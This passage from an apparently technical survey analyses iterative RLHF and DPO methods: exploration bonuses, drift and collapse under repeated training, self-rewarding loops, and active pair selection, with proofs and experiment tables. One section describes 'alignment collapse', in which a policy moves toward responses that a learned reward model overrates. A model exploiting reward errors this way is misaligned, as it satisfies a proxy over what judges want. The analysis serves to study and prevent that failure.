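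Li and Yan show that, with probability at least 0.16, the policy stays at least 0.5 short of optimal in every round from the second up to round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. When $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 3, this limit is about 10 rounds, and the good response has a probability of at most 4.5%. When the ratio is 10, the limit is 11,013 rounds, and the probability is at most 0.0045%. They note that InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF, worked best with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the ratio is 50 and the limit exceeds $10^{21}$ rounds.

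Plain random sampling would do far better here. A policy that kept drawing each of the three responses with equal probability would have only a 0.03% chance of missing the good one for ten rounds.

The failure occurs because a preference label depends only on the difference between two rewards. A slot machine's payout depends only on the arm pulled, so a player can be optimistic about all the arms at once. With preference labels, VPO overestimates the two poor responses relative to the good one, which is the same as underestimating the good one. The policy then keeps comparing the two poor responses, and those labels can't correct the underestimate. Self-guided exploration can therefore fail by underestimating a response as well as by overestimating one.

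The example assumes that VPO finds the exact optimum in each round. Because the labels don't determine the good response's reward, even a tiny $\alpha$ is then enough to determine it. A real training run takes a limited number of small steps, so a tiny $\alpha$ would have a smaller effect. The example also treats the three responses as unrelated, while a language model would generalize between similar ones.

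### Comparing with a weak opponent

Li and Yan construct another example in which XPO's sampling also fails to solve this problem, even though it compares the policy's response with one from the reference. A bad response has reward 0, the best has $r_{\max}$, and a runner-up has $r_{\max}-2$. The reference gives probability $1/\kappa$ to each of the two better responses and the rest to the bad one. When $\kappa$ is large, nearly every comparison is therefore against the bad response.

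Suppose $r_{\max} = 10$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best response loses to the bad one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the runner-up loses to it about once in 3,000. Both would win almost every comparison, so these labels barely help to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the best response would beat the runner-up 88% of the time. As long as the labels contain only wins over the bad response, the bonus sets both rewards to $r_{\max}$, and the policy produces the two responses equally often.

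Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, this scheme stays at least 0.01 short of optimal in every round from the second up to $\min(\kappa, \tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}})$. These constants are conservative. With $r_{\max}=10$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\kappa=1{,}000$, a policy that splits evenly between the two better responses falls short by 0.93. The limit of $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}$ is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which has an exponential factor in the reward range for the same reason.

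The reason is the shape of the logistic function. When two responses are equally good, an error of 0.001 in the estimated chance of preferring one corresponds to an error of 0.004 in reward. When one has a reward higher by 5, the curve is nearly flat, and the same 0.001 corresponds to an error of 0.15. Xie and colleagues called this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reply that the dependence comes from comparing responses of very different quality, which an algorithm can avoid.

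Their algorithm, SE-POPO, draws one response from the current policy and the other from a sampler. It periodically replaces the sampler with the policy learned so far, so the opponents improve too. Its bonus is based on the policy's predicted chance of beating the sampler rather than on a predicted reward. Chen and colleagues prove that when a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in the chance of winning. With suitable opponents, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the reward range.

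The remedy of Li and Yan is similar. They use the latest policy as the calibration policy in each round and compare one response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. The bonus then makes the new policy favor responses that might improve on the current one, and the comparison tests exactly that. Total regret grows at most as

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the reward range and the number of responses. The exponent is 0.52 for $\beta = 0.1$. A reference that neglects good responses adds a factor of $\kappa^\beta$, which is about 2 for $\kappa = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With a fixed reference as the opponent, by contrast, the regret would grow at least in proportion to $\kappa$.

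This result covers a finite list of responses to a single prompt, and the bound includes the square of the number of responses. A language model can write so many different texts that the bound's numerical value is of no practical use. The design principle is easier to apply to language models: the judge should compare responses whose relative quality is uncertain and affects what the policy will do next.

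### Bonuses that cancel or pull back

Li and colleagues raise a broader criticism of exploration bonuses. They study one that includes the KL penalty but no calibration,

$$B_0(r) = \max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} = \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Replacing $r$ with the implicit reward turns each term of the sum into $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_\theta$, so the sum is 1 and the bonus is zero for every policy. Training with this bonus therefore leads to the same set of policies as training without it. A separate reward model could still increase $B_0$ by adding a constant to all its rewards for a prompt, but the optimal policy would not change.

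Li and colleagues then replace the KL penalty with related measures of distance. One of them is forward KL, which swaps the two policies and penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. The same substitution now gives, apart from constants,

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is SELM's bonus with the opposite sign. It is largest when the policy equals the reference, so a term meant to encourage exploration pulls the policy back toward responses that were already likely. They prove the same for a whole family of distance measures between forward and ordinary KL, and for some others.

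The result for ordinary KL doesn't apply to the published objectives of SELM, XPO and VPO, because each includes some form of calibration. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference's responses, which leaves the extra term derived above. XPO has the same term, derived differently. VPO requires the reward to average zero under the calibration policy, which rules out raising the bonus by adding a constant to the reward. The result doesn't apply to SELM's simplest version either, because that version has no KL penalty to cancel the reward. It does apply to Chen and colleagues' summary of all three methods, which keeps the KL penalty but omits the calibration.

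Calibration also matters for the other distance measures. If the bonus subtracts the reference's average reward, the expression inside the maximum is zero when $\pi$ is the reference itself. The maximum therefore can't be negative, and it is zero when the policy stays at the reference. With any distance measure, a bonus calibrated this way can only reward moving away from the reference, but it no longer reduces to SELM's simple term.

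Li and colleagues also criticize VPO's implementation for using rejected responses as samples from the calibration policy, even though their rewards needn't average zero. This objection seems minor, because Cen and colleagues point out that one can shift any reward to meet the condition. A bigger departure from the theory is that the rejected responses change as the trained policy changes, while the calibration policy should stay fixed.

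### A general bonus and its results

To fix the uncalibrated bonus, Li and colleagues propose a family of terms called the General Exploratory Bonus. They consider a bonus optimistic if it pushes a response's probability up more strongly, or down less strongly, the less often earlier policies have sampled that response. In practice, they use the response's probability under the reference policy as a proxy for past sampling. One member of the family subtracts the average probability that the policy assigns to reference samples. SELM's term, which subtracts the average log-probability, also belongs to the family.

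They tested the bonuses in three rounds of training on UltraFeedback prompts, with a separate reward model supplying the preferences. With a KL penalty, plain iterative DPO beat the starting model 78.4% of the time for Mistral-Instruct and 73.1% for a Llama-3 model. SELM, XPO and VPO changed these rates by −1.5 to +1.3 points, and none of them was the best of the three on both models. The new bonuses raised them by 1.2 to 2.6 points. When GPT-4 judged the Llama models on AlpacaEval 2.0, two of the three new bonuses improved on DPO and one did slightly worse.

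The uncalibrated bonus largely behaved as the theory predicts. It had no effect under ordinary KL. Under the Hellinger distance, which lies between ordinary and forward KL, it lowered the win rate by 1.2 points on Mistral and 2.9 on Llama. Under forward KL, it lowered the rate by 3.6 points on Mistral but raised it by 0.6 on Llama.

Exploration made more difference when the reference model rarely produced good answers. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They then trained the model on the remaining 12,000, pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. They counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

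| Test | DPO | DPO with a new bonus (range over three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8 to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6 to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2 to 29.5% |

The policy's mistaken preferences don't affect a program that checks answers, and whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on the probability the policy assigned to it. Optimism is most likely to help under these conditions, because the external labels are reliable and good responses are rare.

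A response's reference probability is still a poor measure of uncertainty. The good response in Li and Yan's first example was common, with a reference probability of one third, but was never compared, and a rare response can have plenty of labels.

### Counting past samples

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, base the bonus on the collected data instead. They object that bonuses like SELM's rely on the language model's own likelihoods, which don't show how confident the learned reward is. Their method, COPO, adds to the DPO objective

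$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right],$$

where $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the response has appeared in the data and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The form matches the $c/\sqrt n$ of the optimistic slot-machine player.

Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so a literal count would be useless. COPO estimates a pseudo-count with a small network that takes in the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. Each time a response appears in the data, the method flips a set of fair coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them. For each coin, the best prediction for a response that appeared $m$ times is the average of its $m$ flips, and the square of that average has an expected value of $1/m$. The network's squared output therefore estimates the inverse of the count. Similar responses have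 similar representations, so they partly share a count.

Bai and colleagues prove that regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, for an idealized version in which the reward is a linear function of known features. The bound is also proportional to $2 + e^{-B} + e^{B}$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward parameters. This factor is about 22,000 at $B = 10$, so counting doesn't remove the exponential dependence on the reward range.

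It would help in Li and Yan's first example, however. After 100 comparisons between the two poor responses, each has a count of 100 and the good response has a count of zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonus is 1 for the good response and about 0.1 for each of the others, so the policy would soon write the good response and a judge could compare it. Counting helps less in the example with the weak opponent, because the best response and the runner-up both reach high counts through comparisons with the bad one. Their bonuses then shrink even though the labels so far give little evidence of which of the two is better.

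## Theory of repeated training on data the policy produced

Exploration can improve the labels, but repeated training can make a policy drift even when the labels are perfect. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues study this drift mainly for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a simple exact solution.

### One round of IPO, then several

For a labeled pair, let $h$ be the change that training has made to the log-odds of the winner against the loser:

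$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $h$ is the implicit reward gap divided by $\beta$, and $1/\beta$ is called the inverse temperature. DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO instead minimizes the average of $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, so every label pulls $h$ toward the same finite target.

Suppose a judge prefers response A to response B 70% of the time, the reference gives them equal probability, and the inverse temperature is 5. The target is then 2.5, so 70% of the labels pull A's log-odds against B toward +2.5 and 30% pull them toward −2.5. The best compromise is the average, $0.7\times2.5-0.3\times2.5=1$, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1, so the policy writes A 73% of the time.

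With more than two responses, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the probability of drawing $j$ for a comparison. The solution is

$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{w_i/\beta}, \qquad w_i=\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}.$$

It has the same form as the tilted reference that DPO starts from, with the win rate $w_i$ in place of the reward. The win rates of A and B always differ by 0.2, however often each is drawn, so every round adds 1 to the log-odds of the reference. The table shows how often the policy writes A.

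| Round | Reference replaced each round | Original reference kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |

This drift can occur without estimation error, as in the earlier example of a moving reference, so it is not a winner's curse. More labels would not stop it, because the judge prefers A 70% of the time regardless of how often the policy generates it.

DPO moves the policy further at the same $\beta$. A 70% preference corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 0.85, so the log-odds rise by 4.2 and the probability of A reaches 98.6% in one round.

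Noise in the labels also causes random drift. Suppose the judge has no preference between A and B, and the developer collects five fresh labels in each round of IPO. Each round's error replaces the previous one if the reference stays fixed at the original policy, but the errors add up if the reference moves every round. After ten rounds with a moving reference, there is a 48% chance that one of the two responses has at least 95% of the probability. The labels are unbiased in every round, but they don't correct the drift because they are no more likely to favor the response that has fallen behind.

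### How the choice of opponents matters

When there are three or more responses, the sampling distribution affects the result because it determines which opponents each response is compared with. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −4, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. A beats C 99.3% of the time and B beats C 98.2% of the time, so comparisons with C hardly distinguish A from B. If 90% of the samples are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, one round of IPO at an inverse temperature of 5 puts the odds of A against B at 1.18 to 1. If only 10% are C, the odds are 2.84 to 1. As a policy produces fewer poor responses, comparisons with its own samples therefore distinguish more clearly between the good ones.

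Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for strongly transitive preferences, where a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Moving samples toward higher-ranked responses widens the gap in win rate between two responses if the better one's advantage is concentrated on highly ranked opponents. They show that this condition holds among the good responses when there are a few of them and many poor ones, but it can fail elsewhere. In the example, the difference in win rate between B and C falls from 0.41 when all three responses are equally common to 0.28 when 90% of the samples are A.

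Sampling from the policy can also correct a wrong ranking. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If all three are sampled equally, B has the highest win rate because it beats C so often, and the trained policy produces B more often than A. But this policy produces C only 11% of the time. If the next round compares the policy's own samples and keeps the original reference policy, the new policy produces A 1.28 times as often as B. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution ranks a response that beats every other one head to head first for every set of preferences, although a suitable distribution exists for each set.

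For DPO, they prove that the sampling distribution makes no difference if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that it always matters otherwise. DPO finds the rewards that reproduce each response's average win rate against the sampled opponents. They also prove that small shifts toward uniform sampling, or toward the lowest-ranked response, reduce a weighted average of the gaps, assuming the fitted rewards already differ widely.

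### Oscillation and collapse

Chen and colleagues introduce two parameters to study many rounds of training. The first, $\alpha$, sets how closely the reference follows the latest policy, from 0 (the reference stays the original) to 1 (the latest policy replaces it). The second, $\lambda$, is the share of samples drawn from the latest policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source.

Preferences can form a cycle when judges weigh several qualities or disagree with each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. If the policy writes mostly A, most comparisons are against A, so C wins most often and the next policy shifts toward C. It then shifts toward B, and then back toward A. Equal probabilities are a resting point, but policies near it move away in widening circles if

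$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

With 70% preferences, an inverse temperature of 5 and all samples from the policy, this happens once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.82. With full replacement, it happens for any cycle and any $\beta$, as long as some samples come from the policy. Small deviations in this example grow by 15% per round under full replacement and complete a turn in twelve rounds.

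For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large. Suppose preferences form a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next with the same probability. At $\beta=0.1$, with the original reference and all samples drawn from the policy, a probability of 55% is enough to make DPO oscillate, while IPO oscillates only at about 67%.

If preferences are strongly transitive, however, and every response is strictly better than the next against at least one opponent, full replacement of the reference drives the probability of the top response to 1 and the policy's entropy to 0. With partial replacement, the policy never collapses completely but can come very close. In the two-response example, A's log-odds approach $1/(1-\alpha)$, so A's probability settles at 88% for $\alpha=0.5$ and at 99.995% for $\alpha=0.9$.

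Collapse doesn't require sampling from the policy, though Chen and colleagues list it among the causes. Sampling has no effect in the two-response example, so a developer who drew every pair from a fixed dataset and replaced the reference each round would get the same 73%, 88% and 95%. Their conclusion that the choice of original reference can't fundamentally prevent concentration is true at extreme settings, but at $\alpha=0.5$ a reference that made B ten times as likely as A would leave A at 42%.

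They prove that IPO converges to a single policy, whatever the starting point, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert<1,$$

where $\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert$ measures how far the table of preferences is from indifference. The condition is cautious: the two-response example meets it only for $\alpha$ below 0.5 when all samples come from the policy, but converges for any $\alpha$ below 1. The corresponding condition for DPO is too strict to use. With four responses, the original reference and $\beta=0.1$, it allows at most about 0.16% of the samples to come from the policy.

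### Simulations built from human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair, they picked one of the five qualities at random and turned the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This method allows preference cycles, but only 118 of the sets of four responses had one, and 4,924 were strongly transitive. They then applied the IPO and DPO updates to these preferences for thousands of rounds.

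Raising $\alpha$ or the inverse temperature generally made IPO oscillate more on the cyclic sets and lowered the final entropy on the transitive ones. For DPO, the strength of the oscillation depended mainly on $\beta$ and $\lambda$ and hardly on $\alpha$. This fits the larger second term in DPO's condition, which can exceed 1 without a contribution from the reference. But drawing more samples from the policy slightly raised the final entropy of both methods on the transitive sets, contrary to the simplest reading of the theory. The behavior of B and C above suggests that this may happen because gaps further down the ranking can shrink when the top response dominates the samples.

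Another test replaced each exact preference with the average of five simulated labels, and the same patterns appeared, though more erratically for DPO. The test reused the same labels in every round, so it doesn't show how fresh labels would change the outcome. None of the simulations trained a language model. Each response was a separate entry in a table of four, whereas a network that learns to favor one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

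### When a separate reward model learns from the policy's outputs

Mistakes come back into the loop when the developer has to estimate the reward. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a separate reward model with parameters $\phi$. Judges label the policy's outputs, and the developer retrains the reward model on them between policy updates. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the parameters that retraining produces, and let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's estimated reward minus its KL penalty. The full effect of changing the policy is

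$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

Ordinary RLHF uses only $\partial J/\partial\theta$, the part of the gradient that treats the reward model as fixed. The other part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, arises because the policy's outputs become the reward model's next training data.

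They show that including this term is equivalent to giving each response a modified reward. The addition measures how training on that response would change the reward model's average score for the policy's outputs. It is simplest when it covers only the effect on the response's own score. For a reward model $r_\phi$ trained by squared error on the true utility $U$, the addition is then proportional to

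$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

An overrated response gets a penalty and an underrated one gets a bonus, both larger where retraining can change the score more.

Without this correction, the policy moves toward any response that the reward model overrates, because the ordinary gradient can't separate true quality from error. Retraining may lower the inflated scores, but by then the policy has moved and can exploit errors elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. It differs from the entropy collapse described above because the policy can settle on responses that judges consider poor.

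The exact steering term is a less reliable safeguard than the simplified one because it is based on the estimated reward after retraining, not the true utility. Suppose a reward model multiplies a single feature by a weight, the policy's responses average +1 on that feature, and an overrated response has a value of −1. Retraining on that response lowers its score by raising the weight, which also raises the average score of the policy's outputs. The exact term would then reward the policy for writing an overrated response.

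### Foresighted policy optimization and its tests

As a remedy, Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization, which adds a version of the steering term to the training objective. The exact version requires inverting an enormous matrix. The relaxed version uses the simplified formula, which requires knowing the true utility. A lookahead version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If a response's score has just fallen, the response was probably overrated.

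Two small experiments used the relaxed version. In one, 50 numbers described each action, but only three of them affected its true utility. The reward model was linear and couldn't represent the true utility, which had a single peak. Ordinary training increased reward by raising the 47 irrelevant numbers, while true utility fell. In the other, ten numbers described each action, and the reward model was a small neural network. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best action and then drifted away. The corrected policy came close to the best action in both experiments.

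These results are better than a developer could expect, because the relaxed correction passes the true utility $U$ to the policy. When the correction's coefficient times $\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$ equals 1, the estimated reward and the correction add up to exactly $U$.

In further tests of ordinary training with the neural network, widening each of its two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Training on all the data collected so far, instead of the 50 most recent samples, did the same, but keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. The failure therefore depends on a reward model that is too simple or that loses old corrections. The earlier argument that outside labels correct a fitted reward does not hold when the model has either fault.

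Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. The policy wrote eight short candidates, the reward model picked one, and the policy trained on it. The reward model was a frozen copy of the original Llama model and favored text to which it assigned a higher average log-probability per token. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

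| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version again had access to the judge's judgment of every candidate. The lookahead version didn't, so its result is more relevant to practice, but that result is weak. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), which reflects variation among questions but not among training runs, since each method was trained only once. The lookahead estimate did correctly identify the direction of the reward model's error for 93% of candidates. But the comparison leaves out the original Llama model, so it can't show that ordinary training made the answers worse.

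### One network in both roles

Gauthier and colleagues leave the case where the policy and the reward model share parameters to future work. For DPO's implicit reward, the split gradient has a simple form. If $\phi$ denotes the policy that defines the implicit reward, the identity from the beginning gives

$$J(\theta,\phi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi).$$

This quantity reaches its maximum of zero when $\theta=\phi$, and its derivatives with respect to both $\theta$ and $\phi$ vanish there. The ordinary gradient and the steering term are therefore both zero, so the policy can't gain anything by exploiting its own current reward, and only the labels change the policy.

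When the reward and the policy share a network, correcting one immediately corrects the other. If an outside label lowers the implicit reward of an overrated response relative to its competitor, the same update makes that response less likely relative to the competitor. But the policy still seldom writes the responses it underrates, which is the problem deliberate optimism is meant to solve.

A developer could account for how the policy's sampling affects its future training loss by rewarding the policy for generating pairs with a low expected loss. The policy would then learn to avoid close comparisons, which are often the informative ones, in favor of pairs whose labels it already predicts well. A pair whose two responses are equally likely to be preferred has an expected loss of 0.69, while a correctly predicted 95% preference has an expected loss of 0.20.

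The lookahead correction changes its meaning too. For a single score, it is the latest reward minus the previous one. With implicit rewards measured against the same reference, this difference is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}.$$

Chen, Liu and colleagues use essentially this score for their self-labels. The score reflects judges' preferences if outside labels caused the policy's last change, but if self-labels caused it, the correction only repeats that change.

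### The case for self-rewarding

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favorable conclusion about loops without outside labels. In their model, the reward of a response is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference policy. In each round, the policy generates $n$ pairs of responses, and a DPO-style regression fits the next policy to the differences in reward.

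A policy's condition number $\kappa$ measures how uncertain the policy is. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the most probable response. If that probability is 0.01 for every prompt, $\kappa$ is 100. It can be much larger for long responses. If the most probable response to every prompt has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

A single round can't reliably fix an uncertain policy. Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new policy gives its most probable response a probability of at most one half. They construct cases in which any algorithm's failure rate is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the condition number of the starting model. The threshold of one half matters because greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, will produce a complete response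 if that response has a probability above one half. Below that, the most probable first token may belong to a different response.

Repeated rounds give a better bound. After $T$ rounds, consider the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its most probable response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

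$$\frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad\text{where}\quad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's policy assigns to its most probable response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two responses. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the policy first becomes consistent with itself and then learns at the usual statistical rate of $1/\sqrt n$. They prove a similar bound for a class of models with continuous parameters. They say the theory fits earlier experiments in which self-rewarding models improved quickly and then leveled off, and they cite work in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

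Such gains have a plausible explanation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different mistakes. The correct answer is then its most probable one, and shifting all the probability to that answer raises accuracy on the question to 100% without any new information.

However, the bound supports less than the interpretation suggests. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so no prompt can contribute more than $1/c$ to $\kappa_0$. The term that shrinks over the rounds is therefore never larger than the constant term $1/\sqrt c$. With $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$ and the largest possible $\kappa_0$ of 100, $B_T$ falls from 20 after one round to 10.9 after three, and can never fall below 10. If the starting model is uncertain, $c$ is small and the bound stays high regardless of the number of rounds.

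### Confidence and quality

Apart from sampling error, the update in this model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

It never changes the order of the responses. What fades is the starting model's uncertainty, while its choice of answer is permanent.

Chen and colleagues call a policy collapsed when its top response has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, while Fu and colleagues define success as a top response with a probability above $1-\delta$. Their theorems are therefore compatible, and both describe a policy that concentrates on one response per prompt. That response is the one judges like best when the labels come from outside and preferences are strongly transitive, but the one the model already favored when the reward is log-probability.

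Two training loops can both succeed by the standard of Fu and colleagues and still push a model toward opposite answers. Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, but the starting model writes A only 40% of the time. With an inverse temperature of 5 and a moving reference, IPO on outside labels raises A to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. The self-rewarding update lowers A to 8% after one round and to less than one in a million after two.

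The implicit reward behaves a little differently from the log-probability because it measures what the last round changed. Suppose one round of training on outside labels raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%. The developer then makes this policy the reference and samples new labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the last round's implicit reward. With enough labels, DPO repeats the same step each round, so the probability of A rises to 88% and then 95%, exactly as it did with perfect outside labels. If noise in the first labels had instead lowered it to 27%, the same procedure would lower it further, to 12% and then 5%.

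The main disagreement is over whether a model's own probabilities are a good guide to quality, and Fu and colleagues make no assumption about this. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 40% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, sharpening lowers its accuracy on that question from 30% to zero. Its confidence rises just as it would if the most probable answer were correct, so only judgments from outside the loop can distinguish the two cases.

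## Experiments where the implicit reward picks the pairs and an outside judge labels them

Several research groups have used a policy's own estimates to choose which pairs an outside judge labels. SELM and related methods change what the policy writes, but most of these methods change only which of its responses the judge compares. Whether the loop reinforces its errors depends on which errors the selection rule finds and how the labels affect them.

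### What a label does to a wrong gap

Take a pair in which the policy scores one response higher than the other by $g$, and so predicts that a judge will prefer it with probability $\hat p = \sigma(g)$. Let the true probability be $p$. DPO widens the gap with a weight of $1-\hat p$ if the judge agrees and narrows it with a weight of $\hat p$ if the judge disagrees. The average push on the gap is therefore

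$$p(1-\hat p) - (1-p)\,\hat p = p - \hat p.$$

On average, an outside label moves the implicit reward gap toward its true value, and the effect is stronger when the policy's error on the pair is larger. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for single responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. DPO makes a response less likely if the policy overestimates how often that response beats the ones it is compared with, and more likely if the policy underestimates this.

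Suppose the policy predicts a 90% preference for one of two responses. If the responses are equally good, the average push is −0.4. If the prediction is right, the pushes cancel, and the updates have an average weight of only 0.18. When the predicted preference is 50%, every update has a weight of 0.5, but these updates also cancel unless one response is better. Labels can therefore correct exaggerated differences when the predicted gap is large and reveal differences the policy has missed when it is small.

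### The largest gaps first

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) send the judge the pairs whose responses differ most in implicit reward, hoping to catch confident mistakes. In each round, they draw a random batch of prompts, and the latest policy writes two responses to each. They keep the 128 pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. GPT-4 labels these pairs, and they train a policy on all the labels collected so far.

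They tested the rule on two tasks. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model completed movie reviews, with 4,000 prompts per batch, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model summarized forum posts, with 2,048 prompts per batch. GPT-4 also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts, comparing the reviews with those of the starting model and the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives average win rates over nine runs. The combined rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gaps among them.

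| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Largest gaps | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The rules perform alike at 128 labels because the policy is still identical to the reference when the first batch is chosen, so every implicit reward is zero and there are no gaps to rank. After that, choosing the pairs with the largest gaps beats random choice by 1 to 6 points. The one-point lead on summaries is within the noise, but the other leads are at least twice their standard error. On reviews, choosing the largest gaps gave almost the same win rate with 512 labels as random choice did with 768.

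Correcting the policy's ranking mistakes may not explain the whole gain. Pairs with large measured gaps also tend to differ more in true quality, so GPT-4's labels for them are probably more consistent. The policy may learn faster from these clearer comparisons even when it already ranked them correctly. Because GPT-4 both labels the pairs and evaluates the policy, the win rates also can't show whether the policy has learned preferences specific to GPT-4.

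Muldrew and colleagues weaken the loop by discarding the trained policy after each round and retraining from the starting model on all the labels. One round's policy can pass errors to the next only through the responses it generated and the pairs it selected, and an outside judge labels every selected pair. The reference model also stays fixed, and there are at most six rounds. In a smaller test on movie reviews, with three runs, they kept the trained policy and made a single update on each new batch. The largest-gap rule still beat random choice, so its advantage doesn't depend on retraining from the starting model.

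### Calibration on the chosen pairs

A winner's curse would make the policy overconfident on the chosen pairs, so the judge would agree with it less often than it predicts. Muldrew and colleagues came close to measuring this. They sorted the pairs by the policy's predicted preference and by whether GPT-4 agreed with it. Random batches covered the range of predictions fairly evenly, while batches of pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps contained many confident mistakes.

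But a rule that picks confident predictions will find confident mistakes even if the policy is perfectly calibrated. Among 128 pairs with a predicted preference of 90%, a calibrated policy should be wrong about 13 times. Detecting a winner's curse requires comparing the share of mistakes at each level of confidence with the share the policy predicts. Muldrew and colleagues don't report this comparison or a calibration error.

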